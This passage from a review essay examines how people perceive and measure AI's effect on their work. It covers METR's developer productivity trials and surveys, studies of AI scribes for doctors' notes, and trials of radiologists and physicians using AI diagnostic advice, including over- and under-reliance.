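No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so every finished task seemed consistent with a mistaken belief about how AI affected their speed, and that belief could last for months. This explains why the developers didn't correct their error, but not why most of them overestimated AI, since people without feedback could just as easily underestimate it.

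The programmers probably overestimated how much AI helped because they already expected it to make them faster. Their estimate after the trial was so close to their forecast that some may have just repeated their expectations. Yu and colleagues found that this kind of optimism was largely specific to AI. Their participants predicted that AI would cut their time on a task from 97 seconds to 41, but that help from another person would cut it only from 94 to 83.

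The economists and machine-learning experts who predicted METR's result overestimated how much AI would speed up the developers, and by more than the developers themselves did. These experts had not worked on any of the tasks, so their error could not have come from finding the work easier, forgetting time spent waiting, or remembering the successes best. At least some of the optimism about AI must have existed before the developers started work.

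## METR's repeat trial and later measurements

METR ran its second trial to see how newer tools affected the result. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the figures in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and warned that the figures were unreliable evidence of AI's current effect.

The repeat trial used the same basic design as the first. Ten of the 57 participants had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The 57 supplied data on more than 800 tasks. METR paid them $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate. During 2025, many open-source developers also began using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out longer tasks on their own.

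| | Change in time taken | 95% interval | Time for a 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
| Repeat trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
| Repeat trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

METR writes of "a speedup of -18%", meaning that tasks took 18% less time when developers could use AI. Taken literally, the phrase would mean a slowdown.

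Both intervals for the repeat trial include zero. Combining the two groups gives a change of about −6%, with an interval of very roughly −17% to +5%. The returning developers appear to have gained more than the new ones, but chance could easily produce a difference that large between groups this small.

The change since the first trial is harder to attribute to chance. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it in the first trial and 18% less time in the repeat, so the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by about 31%. Treating the two estimates as independent, the interval for that fall runs from about 5% to 50%. But the ten developers who came back may not be typical of the original 16, and it would be fairer to compare their new results with their own earlier ones.

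### Why METR distrusts the figures

The biggest problem was that more developers than before declined to take part, because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. One who did join compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The developers who declined expected the most from AI. If they also gain the most from it, the trial's estimate of the speedup is too low.

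Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some of their tasks, which biases the estimate in the same direction. One developer avoided submitting problems that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. By those estimates, AI would cut the time by 90%, and a trial without such tasks can't measure the saving. The lower pay probably made both problems worse, though METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main cause.

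Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had submitted if random assignment ruled out AI, and one finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks. This distorts the comparison more than withholding tasks does, because abandoning a task after assignment removes it from only one condition. When developers withhold tasks before assignment, the remaining tasks are still split randomly between the two conditions.

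In an invented example, half of a developer's tasks are small fixes that take 60 minutes with or without AI. The other half are large features that take 240 minutes without AI and 120 with it.

| What happens to the large features | Average without AI | Average with AI | Simple comparison | With METR's adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer submits and finishes all of them | 150 minutes | 90 minutes | −40% | −29% |
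| Developer withholds all of them | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| Developer submits them but abandons those without AI | 60 minutes | 90 minutes | +50% | 0% |

The last column assumes that the developer correctly forecasts the time without AI and that METR adjusts for those forecasts as it did in the first trial. The first row's figures differ because the adjusted method averages percentage changes, so large tasks count for less. In the last row, abandoned work makes a helpful tool look harmful. The adjustment removes the false slowdown but can't show the time saved, because there are no large features completed by hand for comparison.

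The timing problem could bias the results in either direction. Some developers found it hard to say how long a task took when they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. Suppose someone spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its code, and fixes another bug while the agent runs for 40 minutes. Recording 60 minutes makes AI look too slow, while recording 20 makes it look too fast if the developer lost another ten minutes getting back into the first task. Time per task also misses a benefit of agents, since a developer who keeps two running may finish more in a day even if neither task takes less of their time.

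Differences in quality could also bias the estimate in either direction. If developers write more tests and documentation when AI is available, they spend part of the saved time on extra work, and the estimate understates how much AI helps. If the AI-assisted code is worse, some of the apparent time saving comes from lower standards. METR heard of differences in code quality and in the amount of documentation and testing. It considered these problems, along with those of timing and unfinished tasks, less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

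METR concludes that the trial probably gives a lower bound on the speedup and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data very weak evidence for how much more. The conclusion about direction is reasonable, since the two main problems both make AI look less useful than it was. The size of the bias depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most, which METR could not observe. If developers withhold the tasks on which they believe AI would save the most time, but those beliefs are unrelated to the real savings, the missing tasks are much like the rest and their absence causes little bias. The first trial found such beliefs badly wrong on average, though developers might still be able to tell which tasks suit AI better.

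### Do developers expect most from AI on the right tasks?

An independent reanalysis of the repeat trial's published data compared tasks on which developers forecast that AI would save at least an hour with the rest. Allowing AI cut the time taken by about 12% on the former and about 5% on the others.

One would expect this pattern from people with some sense of where AI helps, but the evidence for it is weak. The reanalysis gives no confidence intervals. Judging from the width of METR's intervals, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups of tasks is more than 20 percentage points, so the seven-point difference could easily be chance.

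The one-hour cut-off is another problem. The reanalysis first used the raw difference between the two forecasts, which gave odd results, and then switched to a threshold, chosen partly because higher thresholds tended to show larger contrasts. A threshold fixed in advance would probably have shown a smaller contrast. Saving an hour is also possible only on a task that takes more than an hour, so the groups differ in task length as well as in how well developers thought the work suited AI.

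The first trial offers some support, because AI also did worst there on the tasks where developers had forecast the smallest savings. Two weak results in the same direction make it somewhat more likely than not that developers can rank their tasks by how much AI will help. They don't show that developers can forecast the size of the savings. A developer who expected to save an hour and got the average saving of 12% was still too optimistic unless the task would have taken more than eight hours without AI.

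The reanalysis also estimated that the overall speedup would be about 20% with the missing tasks included, assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that their gains were near the top of the range in the data. Half may be too high, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks, and they may have withheld only a few. The assumed gains may be too low, because a task that AI cuts from 20 hours to two is far outside anything observed in the trial. The 20% is best read as an illustration of how much the missing data could matter.

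### Faster work and more valuable work

Some developers told METR that agents had changed the kind of work they attempted. That complicates any measure of time saved, as METR (2026) explains in a note on how people shift their time between tasks. The speed gain can refer to the tasks someone would have done without AI (old tasks) or to the ones they choose once they have it (new tasks). Under some simplifying assumptions, the value gain lies between the two:

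$$\text{speed gain on old tasks} \le \text{value gain} \le \text{speed gain on new tasks}.$$

METR's example is an engineer with an eight-hour day who writes four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change and does nothing for documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now produces four documents and eight code changes. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, and the new day's work would have taken 12 hours without it:

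$$\frac{8}{6} - 1 \approx 33\%, \qquad \frac{12}{8} - 1 = 50\%.$$

The engineer has gained more than 33%, because they could change their mix of work. They have gained less than 50%, because without AI they would not have chosen to write eight code changes. The exact figure depends on how well additional code changes make up for documents not written. If the value of the day's work is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

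The measures move much further apart when AI makes something very cheap. If a code change takes five hours by hand and one with AI, the gains in METR's example become 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. METR's staff call something a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it cheap and it adds little value. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Their speed gain is

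$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9 \text{ times},$$

even if nobody visits the website.

METR applies the same reasoning to a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Anthropic's Claude chatbot raises overall productivity by roughly 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. METR finds it plausible that Claude makes translating a particular paragraph five times faster, but not that it speeds up all of a translator's translation work that much. People may be doing more of whatever Claude speeds up most, so even a very large speed gain on the tasks they give Claude could produce only a very small gain in value.

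Records of AI use generally have this limitation, because they contain only work that people chose to give to an AI. They can still help to set an upper bound on productivity gains. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR looked for such a bound on the gains from agents by analysing 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff.

The ranking of the three gains also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each kind of work. In a footnote, METR points out that people divide their time according to the gain they perceive, and that this could reverse the order. For example, the same engineer might believe that AI speeds up documents when it actually lengthens each one from 60 minutes to 72 and makes no difference to code changes. If they then write five documents a day, that takes six hours and leaves time for only two code changes. They finish seven pieces of work instead of eight,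 a loss of 12.5%. With an equal mix of documents and code changes, the loss would have been only about 9%. Under self-directed delegation, someone who misjudges AI in this way loses time on each task it slows down and also takes on more of those tasks.

### What technical workers reported in 2026

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They reported a median speed gain of 3 times, but only 1.4 to 2 times on three questions about value. METR had expected the speed gain to be higher, because people were probably using AI for extra work of little importance, but was surprised that the difference was not larger.

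Respondents' estimates of value also depended on how the question was worded. METR asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. It also asked how long the respondent would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would need two months to match one month's work should answer that half the value would remain. METR designed the questions to produce consistent answers, but the answers differed noticeably.

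Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work in March 2025 worth 1.3 times as much. METR was running its first trial then, and the programmers in it came away believing that AI had sped them up by a similar amount, when it had slowed them down. The survey reached different people doing more varied work, so its respondents may have been right. Still, their estimates, made a year later, were no more modest than the ones the trial contradicted. The median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

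METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group in the survey. METR suggests four explanations:

- They know about the earlier perception gap and have corrected their estimates towards the truth.
- They know about it and have corrected too far.
- Their work differs from other respondents' work.
- They have less freedom to move towards tasks where AI adds a lot of value.

METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If this is right, knowing that people overestimate AI improves their own estimates, which would be an easy remedy. But the survey didn't measure anyone's actual gain, so the lower estimates might be more or less accurate. A fifth possibility is that the outsiders who replied were mostly enthusiasts, since METR's own staff were far more likely to take part than the outsiders it emailed. In that case, the outsiders' answers would be higher than the staff's even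 if everyone judged their own work correctly. Giving both groups the same tasks, with and without AI, and asking them to estimate the difference would show whether METR's staff are more accurate or just more cautious.

METR also examined the seven respondents who had claimed a value gain of at least 10 times on two or more questions. It looked at published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It had doubts about another two because their descriptions did not fit its sense of what agents could do. A fifth appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. It knew too little about the last two to judge. METR therefore did not clearly confirm any of the seven claims, but it selected them for being extreme, so they are weak evidence about the median respondent.

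As a different kind of check, METR asked respondents how much of their salary they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29%. This suggests they value the tools highly, but METR considers the evidence weak. Employers receive much of the benefit of faster work, so employees might be willing to pay far less than the tools are worth. Answers also varied enormously, and some people offered more than their whole estimated wage.

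### Perceived and measured gains in other coding studies

Surveys tend to give higher estimates than field experiments. Part of the reason may be timing. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys came later, when AI could do more.

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants. They collected 167 results from the 27 that explicitly studied productivity and classified each by direction.

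| | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 results from people's perceptions | 71.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| 77 results from objective measures | 54.5% | 14.3% | 29.9% | 1.3% |

Perceived gains are positive more often than measured ones, and the difference is statistically significant. Wittig and colleagues call their test exploratory because it treats several results from one paper as independent.

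The table also doesn't show a perception gap of 17 percentage points, because it counts the direction of results and ignores their size, and the perceptions and measurements often come from different studies of different tools. The researchers' classification rules could also explain some of the difference. They counted a statistically tested result as positive only if it was significant, but counted a survey result as positive if that was the most common answer. A small experiment in which AI saved time could therefore count as neutral, while a survey with a modest majority in favour would count as positive. Some surveys also gave respondents no way to report harm. A developer who disagrees with the statement that AI improves their productivity may mean that it made no difference or that it slowed them down.

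Developers in the review often reported that an assistant made them more productive, but five of the eight results on the assistants themselves were negative, mostly because of wrong or invented output. People can evidently notice a tool's mistakes and still believe that it helps them. They may be right if the tool saves more time than its mistakes waste, but the METR programmers who complained about unreliable code also believed that the tool helped them, and they were wrong.

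People don't always overestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that programmers with AI built a basic web server 56% faster in the earlier experiment but put their own gain at about 35%. This is uncertain evidence of underestimation, because the interval for the measured gain, 21% to 89%, includes 35%. The result fits Becker's caution that people's reports are unreliable but not necessarily too high. People have more room to underestimate AI on a short, self-contained job of the kind it handles well than on a fix in a large old codebase.

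### Experiments in which everyone keeps AI

After the repeat trial, METR considered several ways to deal with developers' refusal to work without AI. It could pay more and run shorter, more intensive experiments. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop developers from withholding particular tasks but make even more of them decline to take part. It could also choose the task for them.

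METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud's pilot of the last approach. Participants all had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes an AI model. They were randomly assigned to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older model Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

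The pilot avoids the two largest problems of the repeat trial because participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't withhold tasks. Tasks took 45% less time with the newer model than with the older one, Opus 4.6. The pilot can't show how either model compares with working without AI, because that would require knowing how much Opus 4.6 itself affected the time taken.

The task also suits AI better than much research does. A program's running time is easy to measure, so a person or an agent can try a change and find out at once whether it worked. The limit applied only to active human time, so a model that can work longer without supervision would do well even if the whole job took just as long by the clock. These are good reasons not to apply the figure to a researcher's whole week. The fixed task also removes the choice of what to hand to AI.

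The 1.8 figure measures performance but not whether the participants knew how much their model was helping. A later version could ask people to predict their progress beforehand and to estimate afterward how long the same result would have taken with the other model. It would then measure beliefs and performance on the same task, as METR's first trial did for work with and without AI.

A US export control directive cut off all customers' access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026. The best model still available, Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard test of AI coding. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compares how the share of pull requests that projects accepted changed among Fable 5 users and among developers who had never used it. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any difference between those changes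 comes from losing the model. The study also follows eight other model upgrades between February and September 2026, though developers chose when to make those switches. It found that higher scores did not bring more finished work.

Both results can be right. The pilot compared Fable 5 with a model older than Opus 4.8, so there was probably more to gain. A better model can also halve the time someone spends on a change without raising the acceptance rate. The number of changes accepted per week, which the study used for the other upgrades, is a better measure of output, but a trivial fix still counts as much as an important one.

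METR has also tried to measure AI's effect on a whole company. A small team spent 11 weeks on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examining model performance, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

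A company's overall progress depends on what its staff produce together, so it is a closer measure of value than the time one employee saves on a task. But it can't show whether individual employees judge their own gains correctly, since a company could double its pace even if many of its staff were wrong about which parts of their work AI had sped up.

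## Doctors using AI for notes and for diagnosis

METR's programmers recorded their own time, and the technical workers in its survey gave only their impressions. Doctors' time on paperwork is easier to check, because the electronic health record logs how long each doctor spends reading, writing and editing notes. Researchers can compare those logs with doctors' own estimates. In diagnosis, they can compare a doctor's answer with both an agreed answer and the AI's advice to see whether the doctor ignored good advice or followed bad advice.

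### AI scribes and the time doctors spend on notes

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the patient's record. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the doctor asks everyone in the room for consent and starts the tool on a smartphone. A draft appears in the record soon after the recording ends, and the doctor reads it, corrects it and signs it. The scribe saves time only if correcting the draft is quicker than writing the note.

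*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that ran for two months from November 2024. The researchers assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival product, Nabla, or write notes as usual.

| | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which doctors used it | 33.5% | 29.5% |
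| Change in note time compared with control group | −1.7% | −9.5% |
| 95% interval for that change | −9.4% to +5.9% | −17.2% to −1.8% |
| Change in reported task load (scale of 0 to 400) | −39.9 | −31.7 |

Nabla saved a modest amount of time. The result for DAX is unclear, since the interval runs from a saving almost as large as Nabla's to a loss of 6%. The difference between the two products is close to what chance could produce, so the trial is weak evidence that either is better.

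The doctors decided when to use the scribe, and *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* reports that about 15% of those who were given one never used it. If Nabla's whole saving came from the visits in which doctors used it, and the notes for those visits were of ordinary length, each note took about 32% less time (9.5/29.5). Using Nabla for every visit might not cut total note time by that much, because doctors may have picked the visits that suited it best.

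DAX users reported at least as large a drop in task load as Nabla users, although DAX barely changed the time they spent on notes. Knowing they had the tool may have influenced their answers. But a scribe could also make notes easier to write without saving time, because the doctor no longer has to remember everything the patient said. Doctors in both groups reported occasional clinically significant mistakes in the drafts, so they still had to read them carefully.

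#### What doctors believed about their own savings

The UCLA trial did not compare doctors' beliefs about time with the logs. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues, 2026) did so at UCSF, but the study was not randomised and had no control group. It followed 310 doctors who had chosen to adopt a scribe, and compared each doctor's 12 weeks before adoption with 12 weeks after a short settling-in period.

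Of the 252 doctors who answered a survey, 86.5% said the scribe had reduced the time they spent on documentation. Logged time in notes fell across the whole group, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour of clinic. As a group, these doctors were right about the direction of the change, whereas METR's programmers had been wrong. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap* overstates the similarity when it describes the UCSF result as a replication of the programmers' mistake.

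The doctors couldn't tell how much time they had each saved. Adler-Milstein and colleagues found no significant association between a doctor's answer and the change in that doctor's logged time. According to their model, a doctor whose note time had not changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe "significantly" decreased it. For a doctor who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, which is a very large saving, the chance was only 42.5%.

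This is good evidence that a doctor's impression is a poor measure of the time saved, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. The odds ratio per minute was 0.975, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.01. At the lower end, a saving of 20 minutes would multiply the odds of a more favourable answer by

$$0.94^{-20} \approx 3.4.$$

A survey question with so few possible answers would also blur any real connection.

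The scribe also may not have caused the whole fall of 4.9 minutes. Some doctors may have signed up when their paperwork was unusually heavy, in which case it would probably have eased anyway. After adoption, doctors spent about half a minute less on notes per scheduled hour for every additional 10% of visits in which they used the scribe. They used it in 58.7% of visits on average, which would account for about 2.9 of the 4.9 minutes.

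Doctors who had been slow at writing notes before they adopted AI saved the most time, while already efficient doctors saved little. Similarly, AI slowed the programmers in METR's study more on tasks they could do from memory.

Other studies of scribes find similarly small time savings. NEJM Clinician's *AI Scribes EHR Time Real World Data* summarises a study of about 8,600 clinicians, in which those who adopted a scribe spent about two minutes less in the health record per hour of care than those who did not. The adopters had chosen the tool, so this study was not randomised either. One of its authors says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that such small savings are unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* describes a second randomised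 trial, which found a saving of 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day.

Microsoft advertised that DAX Copilot saved an average of five minutes per visit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap* reviews a study in which DAX users initially spent only 5.3 minutes per patient on documentation, and the tool reduced that to 4.5. Microsoft's figure may cover more than writing notes, but a hospital that expected doctors to see extra patients because of it would have been badly disappointed.

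### Radiologists who gained nothing from a better predictor

Getting a diagnosis right matters more than saving a few minutes on notes, and here AI can give doctors information they don't have. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how 227 professional radiologists used such information. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that estimates the probability of various abnormalities on a chest X-ray. It is much older and narrower than today's language models.

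The radiologists read X-rays from 324 past patients. For some they saw only the image, and for others they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. They reported how likely each abnormality was and whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the averaged opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

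The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. But it saw only the image, so the radiologists could still add information from the clinical history. Having that history reduced their average error by 4%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best statistical combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

In the experiment, however, seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, and they took about 4% longer. Their estimates did move about 18% closer to the AI's predictions. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent but less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the range, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

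#### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own estimate. In terms of odds, the version that fitted best was approximately

$$\log(\text{odds with AI}) = 0.26 \times \log(\text{AI's evidence}) + 0.88 \times \log(\text{odds without AI}).$$

"AI's evidence" is the factor by which the AI's prediction would change the odds of an abnormality for someone who knew only how common it is. If the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own evidence were independent, each should get a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of about 0.25, so they under-relied on it.

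The radiologists also mistakenly treated all of the AI's evidence as new. The AI and the radiologist look at the same image, so the radiologist has already taken much of that evidence into account.

Two invented cases show how these mistakes interact. In both, 20% of patients have the abnormality, and the radiologist puts this patient's chance at 10% before seeing the AI's prediction. In the first case, the AI predicts a 40% chance because of a shadow that the radiologist has already noticed and correctly explained by the patient's history. In the second, it predicts a 95% chance because of a spot that the radiologist missed.

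| | Shadow already explained | Overlooked spot |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's estimate without AI | 10% | 10% |
| AI's prediction | 40% | 95% |
| Radiologist's estimate with AI, using the measured weights | 16% | 31% |
| Estimate if the AI's evidence gets full weight | 23% | 89% |
| Correct estimate | 10% | 89% |

The radiologist should trust the AI far more on the overlooked spot. On the shadow, they should not have changed their estimate at all, though giving the AI's evidence little weight made the error smaller. Advice to give the AI more weight would correct the 31% estimate for the spot but worsen the 16% estimate for the shadow.

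A low opinion of the AI does not explain why the radiologists undervalued it. In the closing survey, only 16% considered it inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Carelessness is also a poor explanation, because a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues cite later research suggesting that people with a better idea of their own accuracy gain more from the AI, while neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who gains. That makes sense, because deciding whether to defer to the AI requires comparing its accuracy with your own.

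The researchers also calculated that, if radiologists keep combining evidence this way, most X-rays should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The AI's prediction would determine who reads each X-ray, rather than the radiologist's opinion of when AI is useful. If radiologists used the AI's evidence better, many more patients would benefit from having a radiologist read their X-ray with the AI's prediction.

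The explanation is less certain than the average effect, because the researchers registered the experiment in advance but not how they would choose between models of the radiologists' reasoning. Still, the model they chose reproduces the harm from uncertain AI predictions, which giving too little weight to the AI could not explain on its own.

### GPT-4 as a diagnostic adviser

The radiologists saw the AI's probabilities on the screen, but doctors using a chatbot also have to decide what to ask. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested chatbot use in late 2023 with 50 American physicians, about half of them still in specialist training. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to use ChatGPT with GPT-4 alongside their usual references, such as medical databases and Google, and the other 25 to use only their usual references.

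The physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases based on real patients. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

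The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to +8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it, with a wide interval from 2 to 30.

The trial can't show whether the physicians rejected good advice, because they may never have seen answers as good as the ones the researchers got from GPT-4. The researchers gave it the full text of each case with a prompt they had refined over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own prompts. The distinction matters because doctors who write poor prompts need different help from those who ignore correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists poor prompting, sticking with a first impression and dismissing suggestions that contradicted it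 among the proposed explanations, and notes that the trial tested none of them.

The scoring may also exaggerate how much better GPT-4 was at diagnosis. The final diagnosis earned at most 2 points per case, while the findings for and against the three candidate diagnoses earned up to 12. A language model can write out every relevant finding in seconds, while a physician with ten minutes per case may know the diagnosis but lose points for leaving out half the findings.

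Goh and colleagues suggested training doctors to write better prompts or building good prompts into the software. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach with a custom version of GPT-4 instructed to work through a case with the doctor. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with it than with conventional references, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs, but doctor and AI together still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

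This supports the view that some of the earlier problem lay in how doctors consulted GPT-4, because the instructions did part of the prompting for them, but it doesn't prove it, since the trials also differed in other ways. The kind of question may matter too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a follow-up trial, 92 physicians decided how to care for patients. *AI Consilium* reports that those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

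### Wrong advice to doctors trained in AI

Trials like these mostly measure what doctors do when the AI's advice is good. Qazi and colleagues (2025) deliberately made some of the advice wrong in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

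The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult conventional references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

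| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors lowered accuracy only in those three, the drop there was about twice as large. For the top diagnosis, it was about 29 points before the researchers' adjustment and 37 after it. Physicians would then still have named the right diagnosis in more than half of the cases with wrong advice, which means many of them either noticed the error or did not use the advice.

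Unlike the BCG experiment, this trial had no group without AI. On the three altered cases, one group read bad advice and the other read good advice, so the difference between their results combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. The trial shows how strongly AI advice affected the physicians' answers, but not how much bad advice lowered their performance compared with working unaided.

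A serious problem remained after 20 hours of instruction, including practice in critical evaluation. The training may still have helped, but everyone in the trial received it, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. At BCG, consultants given half an hour of instruction with a warning gave more wrong answers, though the difference may have been due to chance.

Real errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones researchers inserted. An inserted error might clash with the rest of the recommendation, which would help an attentive reader notice it. Half of the cases also contained an error, whereas a doctor who has seen an AI give 50 good answers in a row may read the next one less carefully.

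### What doctors do with newer models

GPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o are now old models, and some results with newer models are much better. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases and then diagnosed them again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among mid-career doctors and from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior ones.

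Those gains of about 25 points are far larger than anything Goh and colleagues found, and senior doctors gained about as much as junior ones. The study was not randomised, though, and some doctors might have improved on a second look without the AI. Rare diseases are a favourable test for AI, because even a senior specialist may never have seen one. The doctors also received the model's suggestions without having to write prompts, and writing prompts may have been one of the obstacles for the physicians with GPT-4.

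*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, tested an AI that made suggestions during consultations. The AI's suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations in which doctors could see it. In 29 of those 51 (57%), the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's mistake.

That result probably overstates how much doctors over-relied on the AI, because a case that misleads an AI can easily mislead a doctor too. The researchers also ran the AI in the background of 120 consultations without showing doctors its suggestions. It was wrong in 47 of these, and in 19 of those 47 (40%) the doctor made the same mistake. The estimated effect of showing a wrong suggestion is therefore about 16 percentage points, rather than 57, and the study was too small to rule out chance (*p* = 0.09).

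*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. It compares 736 pairs of answers, each from one physician answering the same question with and without a language model, and measures over-reliance and under-reliance in the same people.

| Physician's unaided answer | AI's answer | What the physician should do | How often they did it | 95% interval |
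|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Adopt the AI's answer | 64.3% | 56.9% to 71.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Keep their own | 64.6% | 51.0% to 78.4% |

The physicians failed to use correct advice in about 36% of the cases where they needed it, and wrong advice led them away from a correct answer in about 35% of the cases where they should have ignored it. Access to the model still improved their accuracy overall. Both kinds of error were common, though the interval for resisting wrong advice is wide, so the two rates may differ more than they appear to.

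### Why a general rule about trust doesn't fix this

Suppose that a hospital notices its doctors ignoring good advice and tells them to trust the AI more. If they can't tell good advice from bad any better than before, they will accept more of both. The change produces more correct diagnoses only if

$$\text{extra good advice accepted} > \text{extra bad advice accepted},$$

counting only cases in which the advice changes whether the diagnosis is right. Telling doctors to be more sceptical reverses the trade.

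The rates from the 2026 study show when an extreme version of each rule would help. In 100 cases where only the doctor or only the AI is right, rates of about 64% in both directions mean that the doctors reach the right answer in about 64, however often the AI is the one that is right.

| Cases in which the AI is right | Doctors judge for themselves | Always follow the AI | Never follow the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
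| 20 of 100 | 65 right | 20 right | 80 right |
| 50 of 100 | 64 right | 50 right | 50 right |
| 80 of 100 | 64 right | 80 right | 20 right |

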